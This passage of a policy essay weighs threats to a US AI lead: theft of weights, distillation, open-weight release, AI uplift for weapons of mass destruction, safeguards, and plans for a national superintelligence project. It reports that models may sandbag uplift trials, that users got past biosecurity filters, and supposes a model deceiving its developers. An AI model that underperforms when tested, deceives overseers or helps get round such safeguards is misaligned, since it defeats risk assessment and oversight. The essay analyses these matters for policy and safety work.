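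Theft could harm an American lead more than an open release would. A thief can take a model that the developer is still testing, whereas a developer chooses when to publish. The victim may not know that it has lost its lead, and American companies and researchers get none of the benefits of an open model. But the thief has a reason to keep the weights to itself, so theft by China would not necessarily give North Korea or a terrorist group access to them.

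Algorithms are even harder to protect than weights, because an employee can leave with an idea without copying a file. Aschenbrenner expected secret algorithms to help American laboratories as much as a cluster ten or even a hundred times larger would. If the compute needed for a given capability falls sixfold a year, as Ho and colleagues estimated, a tenfold advantage is a lead of about 15 months. A spy who stole the algorithms would erase that lead even if the laboratory kept its weights secure.

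### Copying a model through its answers

Distillation means training one model on the outputs of another. Companies legitimately use it to make smaller, cheaper versions of their own models, but in February 2026 Anthropic accused three Chinese developers, DeepSeek, Moonshot and MiniMax, of using it to copy Claude. According to Anthropic's figures, reported by TechInformed, the three had more than 16 million exchanges with Claude through about 24,000 fraudulent accounts, and MiniMax accounted for over 13 million of those exchanges. When Anthropic released a new model during MiniMax's campaign, MiniMax switched to targeting that model within 24 hours. Anthropic said Moonshot also tried to reconstruct Claude's step-by-step reasoning.

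None of the three companies had replied publicly when TechInformed published its account. Anthropic competes with them and relied partly on technical records that outsiders can't check. But the House Homeland Security Committee says federal investigations also found that major Chinese developers had used false accounts and chains of intermediaries to harvest the outputs of American models.

Copying gives a rival less than theft does. If each exchange contained 2,000 tokens (words or parts of words), 16 million exchanges would amount to 32 billion tokens, about 0.2% of the 14.8 trillion DeepSeek used to train its V3 model. The copier still has to do most of the training itself, so chip controls still slow it down. Claude's answers are valuable because they demonstrate skills that are hard to learn from ordinary text, such as planning and carrying out a long programming task, but the copier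 may acquire only the skills it asked about. *Kimi K3 trails frontier US models by a wide margin on cyber exploits*, an article in The Decoder, suggests distillation may be one reason that model is weak at hacking.

Keeping a model's weights private does not protect it from copying if the developer sells access to it. Anthropic announced new protections in October 2026. According to Zhou, it estimated that they cut the amount of reasoning copiers could extract by 90 to 99%. The protections included a detection system, bans on tens of thousands of accounts and charges for some malicious requests. Anthropic admitted that they reduced its revenue and might disrupt honest customers. It also asked other American companies to adopt similar protections, since copiers could move to a less protected model.

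A laboratory could prevent copying altogether by keeping a model for its own use. It might do so anyway in an intelligence explosion, because using automated researchers itself could be worth more than selling access to them. Copying is therefore a good way to follow commercial models, but a rival would need spies to follow a secret project.

### The case for release

Open weights let outsiders study a model without depending on its developer, and AISI's researchers need them for some of their safety work. A hospital or ministry can run an open-weight model on its own computers, so its data never reaches the developer and nobody else can change or withdraw the model once it is in use. Open-weight models are also cheaper. One of AISI's simulated network attacks cost about $85 to run with Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.5 and an estimated $46 with the open-weight GLM-5.2, which got about as far.

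Defenders can use open-weight models too. Hugging Face used GLM-5.2 to help protect itself during a breach involving OpenAI, according to The Next Web's *Open-weight AI caught the frontier on capability. On safety, it didn’t*. Hugging Face's chief executive, Clem Delangue, argues that systems which stop one attack can stop millions more. Papadatos replies in the same article that extortionists can change their methods in a week, but a hospital can't. Recent evidence supports Papadatos. In October 2026 Epoch AI reported that GLM-5.3 had turned published security fixes for Firefox into working attacks before users received the update, for roughly $1,000 each. Open models may make software safer once everyone has installed the fixes, but for now attackers can strike before that happens.

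Supporters also argue that the country whose models the world builds on will influence technical standards. An essay in Just Security warns that ending American open-weight development probably wouldn't slow China, and would lead governments, universities and start-ups elsewhere to adopt Chinese models. Some already have, including Rio de Janeiro's city government, which built its own model on Alibaba's Qwen, according to Lawfare. American companies are also adopting Chinese models. *US companies’ use of Chinese open weight AI draws rebuke* (Smalley, 2026) names Airbnb, DoorDash and the owner of the coding tool Cursor as examples from the House investigation.

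The House committee compares this with Huawei's telephone equipment, which Congress later set up a $5 billion programme to remove from American networks. The comparison is only partly convincing, because a company can run Chinese weights on American computers with no connection to China, so Beijing can't switch the model off. But tests may miss hidden biases or security flaws in the weights, and the committee says developers have begun to require some large commercial users to negotiate separate licences. Such influence could bring China money and some leverage, but would not by itself give it the most capable AI.

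Competition from free models may also reduce the money available for frontier research. Dean Ball, a former White House adviser who now works for OpenAI, calls open-weight models "inherently decelerationist" for this reason. The International Center for Law & Economics answers that Ball misunderstands how markets create value. It favours a mix of open and closed models. If Ball is right, Chinese releases already weaken the American lead by taking customers from the companies that fund frontier research, and American releases would weaken it further.

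Mark Zuckerberg made the broadest case for wide access in Meta's *The Future is for Everyone*, published on 10 August 2026. If only one person had a superintelligent hacker, he argues, that person could break into almost anything, but if everyone had one, they would use it to secure their own systems. He says the greatest danger comes from laboratories that train powerful models and keep them for themselves. He calls for the United States and its allies to lead in open-source AI, opposes restrictions on foreign open models, and defends distillation on the principle that "you can learn from anything you can observe".

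These positions are hard to reconcile. Zuckerberg also supports chip controls and calls a two-month lead "incredibly valuable", but free copying shortens such a lead, and the immediate release of a frontier model ends it. The essay also concedes that an AI improving itself on a fraction of the world's compute might outmatch everyone else combined. If so, giving everybody the same weights would not create a balance of power, because the owner of the most chips could improve its copy fastest. Anthony Aguirre, quoted in Fortune (2026), rejects Meta's plan as a path to "human replacement and disempowerment" and wants governments to pause advanced AI development. TechTarget's *Zuckerberg's manifesto* notes that Meta seemed to abandon open models earlier in 2026, and the essay promises only to resume releasing "some".

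### US policy since 2024

In July 2024 the National Telecommunications and Information Administration (NTIA), part of the Commerce Department, advised the government not to restrict open weights for the time being. It found too little evidence that open weights add enough risk, beyond that of closed models and other existing technology, to justify limits. It recommended that the government watch for dangerous capabilities and prepare to act if they appeared.

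The weight controls in the AI Diffusion Rule, which never came into force in practice, followed similar reasoning. They exempted published weights, as well as closed models weaker than the best open-weight model. The Trump administration's July 2025 AI Action Plan went further than NTIA and encouraged open models, on the grounds that they could become global standards and so had geostrategic value. It left developers to decide whether to release a model.

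The government then restricted closed models. On 12 June 2026 the Commerce Department told Anthropic that it needed a licence to give any foreign national access to its models Mythos 5 and Fable 5. Anthropic could not check every user's nationality in real time, so it disabled both models worldwide (Khawam 2026, *How Export Controls Can—and Cannot—Reduce the Risks of Open-Weight Models*). Allies and paying customers lost access. The next day Zhipu released GLM-5.2, a weaker Chinese model, and advertised that anyone in any country could download it for free. *US AI restrictions could give Chinese competitors an edge* (Kitson 2026) reports that Anthropic's halt lasted two weeks before it received limited permission to release Mythos 5.

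Some officials considered export controls and other restrictions on Chinese open models that summer. MacCarthy reports that Nvidia and a new trade group, the Little Tech Association, campaigned against the restrictions. Nvidia had a commercial interest because people who run open models need chips. The administration's voluntary safety review of frontier models apparently leaves out open-weight models. MacCarthy objects that Meta would have just as much reason to test the next version of Muse Spark even though it plans to publish the weights. An earlier version had got into an outside company's systems during a test.

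Congress has concentrated on Americans' use of Chinese models. The Star's *Congress advances new bill to give US edge in open-source AI race* (2026) describes a September bill to promote American open models and publicise the risks of Chinese ones. The China FIREWALL Act, which two House members introduced on 1 October, would stop federal agencies from buying Chinese models or software that relies on them. The Senate's draft defence budget law would place a similar ban on the Defense Department, which would also cover models derived from Chinese ones. Neither proposal had become law by mid-October, and Zhou found no general ban on Chinese open models in the US market. In November the House committee recommended building a competitive American alternative, identifying which models companies use, and penalising illicit copying.

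None of these proposals would prevent an American company from publishing a frontier model. The administration might try to do so with an export order like the one it sent to Anthropic, but the order would have to arrive before the company released the weights.

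## Terrorist groups, rogue states and weapons of mass destruction

Terrorists can download an open-weight model as easily as a foreign army can. Many supporters of a US lead argue that widely available advanced AI would give small groups and weak states weapons of mass destruction (WMD). The term covers nuclear, biological, chemical and radiological weapons, and any new weapon of comparable effect.

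### Known weapons and new ones

The argument often combines two claims that need different evidence. One is that current AI models help people make existing weapons. The other is that superintelligence would invent weapons that are deadlier and much cheaper.

Researchers can test current models by giving them to some volunteers and only a search engine to others, and developers can check their own records for misuse. Evidence about weapons that a superintelligence might invent is indirect, because those weapons don't exist yet to be tested. It comes from how well current models do the research that new weapons would require, and from how the cost of destruction has changed in the past.

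In Situational Awareness, Aschenbrenner argues from history that each generation of weapons, from sticks to machine guns to missiles, has made destruction cheaper, and that a century of further progress might produce pathogens that spread silently and that even a terrorist group could afford. The trend is real, but a weapon that costs little per potential death can still be too expensive for a terrorist group to develop. A nuclear warhead is cheap for the number of people it could kill, yet no terrorist group has built one in eighty years, because building the first one requires a state's industry. Biological weapons are more worrying because a contagious pathogen copies itself, so a small release could grow into a pandemic.

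AI already contributes to biological and chemical design. MIT Technology Review's *AIが生物兵器を生む日* (2026) describes an earlier experiment in which researchers reversed the goal of a drug-design program, and it generated designs for 40,000 toxic molecules in six hours, though someone would still have had to make and test them. Guerra (2026), in *Newly created viruses are a warning*, reports that scientists have recently used AI to produce novel viruses. *Harmonizing AI Safety Thresholds* (2026), a comparison of developers' risk limits, cites a test of biological sequence design in which Anthropic's Mythos model scored above the 75th percentile of human participants. These results make new weapons more plausible, but they don't show that such weapons would be cheap or easy to produce.

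### How to calculate uplift

Uplift is how much AI raises an attacker's chance of success beyond what other tools allow. Those tools include search engines, textbooks and, when a developer releases a new model, the older models that anyone can already use.

Suppose 50 groups each attempt one mass-casualty attack, with a 1% chance of success. The expected number of successes is 0.5. If AI uplift raises each group's chance to 3%, the expected number rises to 1.5. If the attempts are independent, the probability of at least one success rises from 39% to 78%.

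| Attempts | Chance of success for each | Successes that new defences prevent | Expected successes |
|---|---|---|---|
| 50 | 1% | None | 0.5 |
| 50 | 3% | None | 1.5 |
| 100 | 3% | None | 3 |
| 50 | 3% | Two-thirds | 0.5 |
| 100 | 3% | Two-thirds | 1 |

AI could increase the number of attempts by convincing more groups that an attack was feasible. Better defences could completely cancel any increase AI gave to an attempt's chance of success. The chance of success without AI matters just as much. If it were one in a million, tripling it would give 0.00015 expected successes across 50 attempts. Nobody knows the true chance, because so few groups have ever tried.

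Expected deaths also depend on how many people each successful attack kills. Help with known weapons mainly raises the chance that an attack succeeds. A new, cheaper weapon could also raise the number of attempted attacks and the number of people killed in each successful one.

### What makes each kind of weapon hard to acquire

The main obstacle to building a nuclear weapon is getting the material. Governments closely guard highly enriched uranium and plutonium, which are made in large, specialised plants. An AI model can explain the physics but can't supply the material. A superintelligence might find a cheaper way to produce it, but someone would still have to build the plant without attracting attention.

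A radiological weapon spreads radioactive material without a nuclear explosion. The material is easier to obtain than the material for a nuclear weapon, but a radiological weapon would probably kill far fewer people.

The main difficulty with chemical weapons is production. A poison doesn't multiply, so an attacker who wants to kill thousands of people has to make a large quantity and spread it effectively. Biological weapons need much less material. The main obstacle is laboratory skill, because living organisms are fragile and written instructions leave out much of what an experienced scientist does by habit.

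The best historical test is Aum Shinrikyo, a Japanese cult that released the nerve agent sarin in the Tokyo subway in 1995, killing 13 people and injuring over 5,000. *Superintelligence Strategy* (Hendrycks, Schmidt and Wang, 2025) describes the cult's expertise as limited and argues that similar groups with AI could do far worse. But Aum was much better equipped than most terrorist groups, with trained scientists, thousands of followers and assets worth hundreds of millions of dollars. It spent years on biological weapons, but its attempts to use them killed nobody. Its sarin factory never reached the output its leaders wanted, and the sarin it used in Tokyo was an impure batch made in a hurry.

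Aum shows that a group may want to kill on a very large scale, and that money and scientific degrees may not be enough to do it. It's less clear what AI would have changed. If the scientists failed because they couldn't work out what was going wrong, an AI with expert knowledge might have made the attacks much deadlier. Its advice would have helped less with accidents and haste in a secret factory.

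### Tests of plans and knowledge

Early trials found little uplift from chatbots. RAND researchers divided volunteers into 15 teams to plan biological attacks, giving some teams only the internet and others a chatbot as well. *A Threshold Exceedance Framework for CBRN Uplift Evaluation in Frontier Language Models* (Gupta, Mohanty and colleagues, 2026) reports that experts found no statistically significant difference in the plans' viability (p = 0.64). If AI had no effect, chance alone would produce a difference at least that large about 64% of the time. In OpenAI's trial, 50 biologists with doctorates and 50 students answered questions about the stages of making a biological threat. Access to GPT-4 raised accuracy by 0.88 points out of ten for the biologists and 0.25 for the students, but neither gain was statistically significant. Both organisations published their results in 2024 but tested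 models from 2023. They also assessed only written work, not whether anyone could carry out a plan.

Models have since become much more knowledgeable. The 2025 Virology Capabilities Test contains hard questions about practical problems in virology laboratories. The best model at the time outperformed 94% of expert virologists, even on questions in their own specialities, according to *LLM Novice Uplift on Dual-Use, In Silico Biology Tasks* (Zhang, Knight and colleagues, 2026). *Harmonizing AI Safety Thresholds* reports that by July 2026 the leading models scored about 52%, against 22% for experts. But experts wrote the questions, and the test does not measure whether a novice would know what to ask or could act on the answer.

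Zhang and colleagues then tested novices. Ten people without a scientific background alternated between working with AI and working without it. Another 47, who had scientific training and could program but were new to biology, mostly did one longer task each. Some tasks allowed up to 13 hours. Novices with AI were 4.16 times as accurate as those with only the internet (95% confidence interval 2.63 to 6.87). They beat experts on three of the four tests that experts had also taken. The models often did better alone, which suggests that the novices were not using them well. All the tasks took place on a computer, and participants knew whether they had AI, which may have affected their effort.

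Gupta and colleagues, most of them at Amazon, covered all four kinds of weapon. They recruited people with at most limited training in the relevant science and asked them to plan attacks that would cause at least 100 casualties. One group planned without AI, another planned with it, and a third planned without AI on the first day and revised the plan with AI on the second. Experts graded the plans without knowing which group had written them. In every field, the AI sometimes gave instruction as good as an expert's, but the study confirmed material uplift only for radiological weapons. For nuclear weapons, participants planned how to acquire and smuggle a weapon or material, but did not have to plan its production. As in the 2024 trials, nobody carried out any part of a plan.

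Reflection AI asked a narrower question, whether its model Beam helps novices more than Kimi K3, which anyone could already use. The *Beam Model Technical Report* (2026) describes a trial in which novices used one model or the other to plan how to reconstruct a virus, and concludes that neither model materially helps novices. The evidence for this is weak because the sample was too small for statistical significance and one participant's result was far from the rest. The trial also compared the models only with each other, so it can't show that neither helps.

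### Trials in a real laboratory

The largest test of AI assistance with hands-on laboratory work took place in Cambridge, Massachusetts, in the summer of 2025. For *Measuring Mid-2025 LLM-Assistance on Novice Performance in Biology*, Hong, Kleinman and colleagues (2026) recruited 153 people with very little laboratory experience. Over eight weeks, the participants worked without human guidance on tasks that model how scientists produce a virus from its genetic sequence, using a harmless virus. The researchers randomly assigned 77 of them to use the internet and the leading AI models, with safety filters switched off, and the other 76 to use only the internet.

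Four people with AI (5.2%) completed the core tasks, compared with five without it (6.6%). When the researchers pooled all the tasks, they estimated that AI made success at a typical task 1.4 times as likely, with a 95% credible interval of 0.74 to 2.62. So AI might have reduced the chance of success by about a quarter or more than doubled it. For the core tasks as a whole, the estimate was 1.3, which would raise the expected number of successes in the earlier example from 0.5 to about 0.7. Both groups rated YouTube as more helpful than any single AI model, perhaps because videos can show how to do things by hand.

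The trial can't rule out an important effect. The researchers had expected success rates of about 19% without AI and 40% with it, but so few people succeeded that they had only a 36% chance of detecting a doubling of the odds. People with AI were also ahead at 21 of the 22 intermediate steps the researchers tracked. The trial also didn't cover a whole weapons project, since participants worked in an equipped laboratory and did not have to obtain materials or combine the tasks into one project.

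A later analysis, *Why didn’t LLMs uplift novices in the lab?* (Rodriguez, Mak and Admans, 2026), suggests that bad advice from the models was a larger part of the problem than it first seemed. In one task, participants had to make a choice on the computer before starting the laboratory work. According to the original figures, 56 people with AI chose correctly but only 12 finished the task, which implied that most had failed at the bench. The participants' notebooks showed that only 29 had used an approach that could have worked, so the success rate at the bench was up to 41%, not 21%. The models had often given wrong advice, and 2026 models no longer make several of the same mistakes. A repeat of the trial might therefore find more uplift, but no one has run one yet.

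### What developers and governments concluded in 2026

More than 30 countries backed the *International AI Safety Report 2026*, published in February. According to Inside Privacy's *International AI Safety Report 2026 Examines AI Capabilities, Risks, and Safeguards*, the report found that general-purpose AI can write laboratory instructions and help solve problems with experiments, but that its effect on real-world risk remains very uncertain. Fattahi (2026), in *International AI Safety Report 2026*, cites the report's finding that 23% of the best-performing specialised biological tools have some potential for misuse. That figure does not measure how much the tools would help an attacker.

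A model reaches Anthropic's CB-1 threshold if it could meaningfully help someone with basic technical training make a known chemical or biological weapon, and CB-2 if it could replace the rare experts needed to develop a new one. In June 2026 Anthropic put Mythos 5 above CB-1 and below CB-2, but said the second judgement was much less clear than for earlier models. It also thought that Mythos 5 without safeguards could significantly help well-resourced attackers. In September it classified Mythos 5.1 the same way, again with some uncertainty. OpenAI had begun to treat a model as "High" risk in biology in July 2025, as a precaution, without definitive evidence that the model could help a novice cause severe harm.

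These classifications depend partly on the judgement of companies that want to sell the models. MCNAIR's *Review of the CB Risk Determination in the Claude Mythos 5.1* criticises Anthropic's reliance on labour-intensive tests. *Harmonizing AI Safety Thresholds* notes that a model may recognise an uplift trial and perform below its real ability, so a low score may not mean low risk.

Records of misuse provide evidence that trials can't, because they involve people with real projects. Anthropic's *Detecting and countering misuse of AI* (2026) covers activity between December 2025 and August 2026. It includes five biological cases, and Fox Business' *Anthropic says it blocked possible efforts to use AI for biological weapons* mentions links to Iran. Ortutay's *Anthropic says it blocked misuse of its AI* (2026) describes a request for help applying for a grant to make the chikungunya virus spread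 more easily and evade immunity. The research might have led to better vaccines or a more dangerous virus. Andrew Weber, a biosecurity expert who read the cases before publication, called them examples of state-sponsored activity, according to The New York Times' *Anthropic says it blocked possible efforts to build biological weapons*. But EconoTimes' *MI5 Warns AI Could Change Biological Weapons Threat as UK Assesses Risks* (2026) notes that Anthropic did not claim the users intended harm. In October 2026 Ken McCallum, the head of Britain's security service MI5, warned that AI could change the biological threat, but said the outcome he feared had not yet happened.

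### North Korea and other weak states

Aschenbrenner uses North Korea as his example of a dangerous weak state. The US government believes that North Korea has a dedicated national programme for offensive biological weapons, but only a "limited ability" to genetically engineer organisms. Aschenbrenner suspects that the country's main constraint is having few top scientists, and asks what would happen if it could use millions of superintelligences instead.

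North Korea is a stronger example than a terrorist group because it has laboratories, money and decades to work, and its own police won't interrupt the project. *Artificial intelligence and biosecurity* (2026), a review of the field, argues that states may gain less from AI in relative terms because they start with more ability, but that even a small improvement could matter more in absolute terms. In the earlier example, raising a state's chance of success from 40% to 60% would multiply it by only 1.5, but would add 20 percentage points, ten times as much as raising a terrorist group's chance from 1% to 3%.

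Stolen or downloaded weights would not give North Korea millions of superintelligences, because it has few chips and little electricity to run them. A few hundred good automated scientists might still help a small programme a great deal. But the programme would have to test any new pathogen, and an infectious disease could spread back to North Korea and kill people there unless the government had secretly prepared a vaccine.

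North Korea would also have to consider retaliation. ScholarPeer's *No Single Safeguard Stops AI-Aided Bioweapons, Analysts Argue* (2026) reports on an analysis arguing that cutting off information and materials may stop a lone attacker, but that other countries mostly have to deter a state programme. North Korea already has nuclear weapons to deter an invasion, so a new pathogen might add little to its security. But deterrence works only if the victim can identify the attacker, and an outbreak is harder to trace than a missile.

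Anthropic's report also describes how AI helped a small weapons programme outside biology. A group in northern Yemen used several copies of Claude in place of software engineers to work on guided rockets and missiles, one with an intended range of more than 2,000 kilometres. Anthropic's safeguards blocked many of the requests, but not all. The group test-fired a rocket, which apparently failed, and returned to Claude within hours to find out why. AI had replaced some scarce engineers, but the group still had to build and test hardware.

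### Skill, motive and defence

Sceptics argue that laboratory skill comes from practice and that no chatbot can provide it. The 2025 trial partly supports them, since most participants failed with or without AI. But many more participants succeeded at growing cells, a task that supposedly depends on such skill, than the researchers had expected. Anthropic also argues that an AI assistant, unlike a website, can help in real time when something goes wrong. Laboratory robots could eventually replace some of the manual work. Lack of skill is therefore a barrier today, but a poor basis for predicting what will happen with much more capable AI.

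Another objection is that very few groups have both the ability and the wish to kill thousands of people. *How to Solve AI Biosecurity* recounts how the Rajneeshee cult contaminated salad bars in ten Oregon restaurants with salmonella in 1984. The cult had a fairly sophisticated laboratory, but it only wanted to keep voters at home during a county election, and nobody died. Most terrorist groups want territory, money or political support, which a pandemic would not bring them. If two groups attempted such an attack rather than 50, and each had a 3% chance of success, the expected number of successes would be 0.06 rather than 1.5.

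Lack of motive reduces the risk but may not keep it low. Groups that lack the ability today have no reason to reveal that they want it, so the number of past attempts may understate how many would try if they could. *Artificial intelligence and biosecurity* also draws attention to insiders, such as laboratory staff, who already have access and can bypass checks. A single trained person with a grievance might need much less help than a cult.

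AI could also strengthen defence by spotting outbreaks earlier and designing treatments faster. Hendrycks and colleagues reply that biology favours the attacker, because a pathogen spreads while scientists are still working on a cure. The COVID-19 pandemic supports their argument. Moderna designed its vaccine within days of seeing the virus's genetic sequence in January 2020, but trials and approval took until December. AI would therefore save more time by shortening trials or production than by speeding up design. Cheap protection against many pathogens, such as better masks and cleaner indoor air, can also help before a vaccine is ready. If superintelligence arrives suddenly, though, attackers might get new weapons before anyone has installed the new defences.

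### Safeguards

Developers can leave dangerous material out of a model's training data. In *Deep Ignorance*, O'Brien, Casper and colleagues (2025) did this with text about biological threats. Their models lost much of the dangerous knowledge without getting worse at unrelated tasks, and further training on up to 300 million tokens of text largely failed to restore it. Filtering is one of the few safeguards that can survive the release of a model's weights. But the models could still use the missing information when someone supplied it in a prompt. Filtering is also less likely to work on a superintelligence, which might deduce the missing information from ordinary biology.

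Companies that make DNA to order can check what customers are ordering and who they are. These checks protect against attackers whichever AI model they use, and even if they use none, because many projects depend on DNA that the attacker can't easily make. Britain issued guidance on such checks in October 2024, but EconoTimes reports that it is voluntary, and an attacker needs only one supplier that doesn't check. Screening also works best against known threats, because the software mostly compares an order with a list of dangerous sequences. A superintelligence might design something new that the list doesn't catch, so screeners would need AI that can predict what an unfamiliar sequence does.

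A developer can also restrict who uses a model and what it will discuss. Anthropic limits direct access to Mythos 5.1 to vetted people and organisations, and its Fable models block many biology questions that could serve either medicine or weapons. Ortutay reports that Anthropic tightened these limits because it could no longer guarantee that its models were too weak to help sophisticated users with dangerous research. Engadget's *Anthropic caught scientists using Claude to further biological weapon research* explains that the restrictions also obstruct honest scientists, because work on a vaccine can look much like work on a weapon.

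Such restrictions have often let dangerous information through. Nearly 90% of the participants in Zhang and colleagues' 2025 tests said they had little difficulty getting sensitive biological information despite the safeguards. SOFX's *Anthropic Safety Report Finds AI Model Assisted Chemical Weapon Development in Testing* reports that in early 2026, in tests where they operated a computer, Claude Opus 4.5 and 4.6 sometimes gave small amounts of help towards chemical weapons. Later safeguards are stricter, but an attacker can avoid them by waiting some months for an open-weight model with similar abilities.

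Several imperfect safeguards can reduce the risk a great deal if they fail independently. Suppose filtered data, restricted access and DNA screening each stop half of the attacks that would otherwise succeed. Together they would cut the 1.5 expected successes in the earlier example to about 0.19. An attacker who downloads an unfiltered model avoids the first two safeguards but may still have to order DNA from a company that screens orders. If every attacker did this, screening alone would cut the expected successes to 0.75.

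## A US-led project to build superintelligence

Guarding model weights, restricting dangerous models and screening DNA orders are now separate tasks for many companies and agencies. Supporters of a US-led project would bring the most important of these tasks under one authority, which would also direct the building of superintelligence (premise 5). This would put the state in charge of work that private American companies now lead. The United States can probably lead for now because those companies are already ahead. Whether it should lead depends largely on how rivals would react and how the government would use its power.

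### Four forms of project

People use "Manhattan Project" to mean anything from a government laboratory to a set of generous contracts. The proposals are easier to compare if we ask who would own the models, who would decide what to build and who could use the result.

| Form | Who owns the models | Who decides | Who has access |
|---|---|---|---|
| State-owned programme | The government | The president and officials | Whoever the government allows |
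| Joint public–private programme | Companies, or companies and the government together | Officials and companies, under contract | The government first, then customers for civilian versions |
| Private labs under state security rules | Companies | Companies, within binding rules | Customers whom the rules allow |
| Voluntary coordination | Companies | Companies | Whoever the companies choose to serve |

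The differences would matter most in an emergency. Suppose a model in training starts to deceive its developers while China is only weeks behind. In a state-owned programme, the president can order the laboratory to stop or carry on, and in a joint programme the president can do so as far as the contracts allow. If the laboratories are private but must obey security rules, officials can forbid the next training run but can't order a company to start one. Under voluntary coordination, officials can only ask companies to stop or carry on.

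State ownership would be the hardest form to set up. In 1952 the Supreme Court ruled that President Truman could not seize the country's steel mills during the Korean War without authority from Congress. The Constitution also requires the government to pay for private property it takes. To nationalize the leading laboratories, a president would probably need a new law and hundreds of billions of dollars.

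Aschenbrenner, the best-known advocate of a national project, expects the laboratories, the big cloud companies and the government to form a joint venture, more or less voluntarily. In "The Project", part IV of *Situational Awareness*, he compares this arrangement to the Defense Department's relationship with Boeing or Lockheed Martin. He expects Congress to provide trillions of dollars for chips and power, and a core team of a few hundred researchers to move to a secure site. He thinks outright nationalisation is possible but unnecessary.

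### Aschenbrenner's case for state direction

Aschenbrenner compares leaving superintelligence to start-ups with letting Uber improvise the atomic bomb. He thinks security alone would justify a government project, because no private company could keep the weights safe if stealing them became the top priority of China's intelligence service. The government could vet researchers, monitor them constantly, limit their freedom to leave and defend the data centres against attack. *America's Superintelligence Project* (Harris and Harris, 2025) describes many other weak points, including the supply of chips, software and electricity, and the stray signals that computers give off.

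RAND's study of model weights partly supports this argument, since its researchers thought no laboratory could resist a top-priority state operation without help from national security agencies. But the government can give that help without owning or directing the laboratories. State agencies also lose secrets. In 2017 a group calling itself the Shadow Brokers published hacking tools from the US National Security Agency. Hackers whom the US government linked to North Korea used one of them in WannaCry, an attack that disrupted hospitals across Britain.

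A project with strict vetting could lose some of its best people. MacroPolo, a think tank that tracked AI talent, found that 38% of the leading AI researchers at American institutions in 2022 had earned their first degree in China, slightly more than had earned theirs in the United States.

Aschenbrenner's next reason is the chain of command. He thinks the head of a company with superintelligence might be able to overthrow the US government, and he doubts that company boards would prevent it. He writes that the special governance structures of AI laboratories collapsed the first time they were tested. He appears to mean OpenAI, whose board dismissed Sam Altman in November 2023 and took him back within five days. The American armed forces could already seize power, but laws, courts and officers who refuse illegal orders have restrained them. Aschenbrenner would rather rely on these institutions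 than on new ones. His argument assumes that these institutions would still restrain a government that commanded a superintelligence, which premise 7 also requires.

Someone would also have to make quick decisions on poor information. Aschenbrenner imagines researchers who want to delay a training run by three months because their safety measurements look ambiguous, just as intelligence agencies report that China has stolen the weights. He thinks regulation is too slow for such a year. He is confident that a government project would handle it better than competing start-ups, but not that it would handle it well.

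Unlike a company, a government can also form an alliance. Aschenbrenner wants democracies to pool their scientists and chips and to build the largest data centres in the US. The United States needs its allies anyway, because its chip supply depends on Taiwan and the Netherlands. But allies may hesitate to send their chips and scientists to a country that can cut off their access, as it did with Anthropic's foreign customers in June 2026.

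Forethought, the research organisation where MacAskill and Moorhouse work, has studied how a US-led coalition could attract members. One model is Intelsat, the consortium that began running communications satellites in 1964. Its members bought shares and voted in proportion to them, and the American member, Comsat, started with about 61%. A similar coalition would treat AGI as commercial infrastructure and could give allies income and some influence while the United States kept control. This might be enough for a country that wanted better AI services, but one that depended on the project for its defence would probably want a veto over some decisions.

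Aschenbrenner's last reason is nonproliferation. He wants the project to use its superintelligence to stop Russia, North Korea, Iran and terrorist groups from using theirs to make new weapons, and to shut down any AI that escapes its developers' control. Only governments could legitimately attempt this. But the project couldn't do it until it had built superintelligence, and it could force Russia to comply only if premise 3 were true. Efforts to stop the spread of nuclear weapons depended on help from the United States' main rival, the Soviet Union, which helped it draft and enforce the Nuclear Non-Proliferation Treaty.

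### The commission's recommendation and the Genesis Mission

The official proposal closest to Aschenbrenner's came in November 2024 from the US-China Economic and Security Review Commission, a bipartisan body that advises Congress. The political scientist Rebecca Gibbons (2026) quotes its call for "a Manhattan Project-like program dedicated to racing to and acquiring" advanced AI in *The Manhattan Project Mindset*. The commission used the term AGI, but defined it as AI that would surpass the sharpest human minds at every task, which is close to superintelligence.

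The commission also proposed a joint programme, in which companies would still build the models. It asked Congress to let the government sign multi-year contracts with leading AI, cloud and data-centre companies. It wanted the Defense Department to give the project's supplies a "DX" rating, the highest priority, which obliges manufacturers to fill those orders first. Critics pointed out that the commission offered little evidence that China was racing to AGI.

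The Energy Department, which runs the national laboratories that grew out of the original Manhattan Project, has moved furthest towards a state programme. Gibbons notes that in February 2025 the energy secretary, Chris Wright, called the AI race "Manhattan Project 2". In November 2025 Trump signed an order launching the Genesis Mission. The order, reproduced in Ballotpedia's *Executive Order*, opens by claiming that America is in a race for global dominance in AI. It directs the department to connect its supercomputers and scientific data in one platform, train AI models for science on it, and use AI agents to plan and run experiments.

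The government owns this platform, but it is meant for using AI in research in fields such as energy, materials and biology. Building superintelligence would take far more computing power than the department has owned. El Capitan, the government supercomputer that became the world's fastest in late 2024, has about 44,000 AI-capable chips, a fifth of the number xAI had in one data centre by June 2025. The Genesis Mission could still help a later project, because the national laboratories have guarded sites and thousands of scientists with security clearances.

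### US policy in late 2026

The Trump administration has mostly asked companies to cooperate. In May 2026 Trump cancelled the signing of an order on frontier models because he feared it would hinder the American lead, according to Fortune (2026). On 2 June he signed another version, which asks companies to give the government access to advanced models for a month before release, down from 90 days in an earlier draft (Defense One, *Trump signs business-friendlier version of AI executive order*, 2026). *Promoting Advanced Artificial Intelligence Innovation and Security* (White House, 2026), as the signed order is titled, attributes American leadership partly to a refusal to stifle innovation with "overly burdensome regulation".

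Ten days later, the Commerce Department issued a licence order to Anthropic, a private laboratory, putting it under a very strict state security rule for about two weeks. The order showed that officials can take control of access to a model without a national project or a new law.

On 29 September the administration returned to persuasion, and the heads of several AI companies signed a voluntary accord at the White House. Microsoft and Amazon did not sign, according to The Next Web. Trump's order that day renamed AI "Super Intelligence" and gave officials 60 days to draft a definition, but it did not change who controlled any model. The vice president praised the administration for preferring to work with AI companies rather than regulate them (Robles, 2026, *White House unveils ‘super intelligence’ executive order and industry accord*).

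Trump announced the Super Intelligence Force on 4 October, with Jay Clayton, the director of national intelligence, as its head. Fortune's *Trump names national intelligence director Jay Clayton* (2026) lists three other leaders: Andrew Ferguson, chair of the Federal Trade Commission; Emil Michael, the Pentagon's chief technology officer; and Scott Kupor, director of the government's personnel office. The Force reports to Trump and his chief of staff, Susie Wiles. Its remit, which does not include building a model, is to coordinate federal policy so that America continues to lead in "Super Intelligence", which here means AI in general, and to consult companies, consumers and religious groups, among others.

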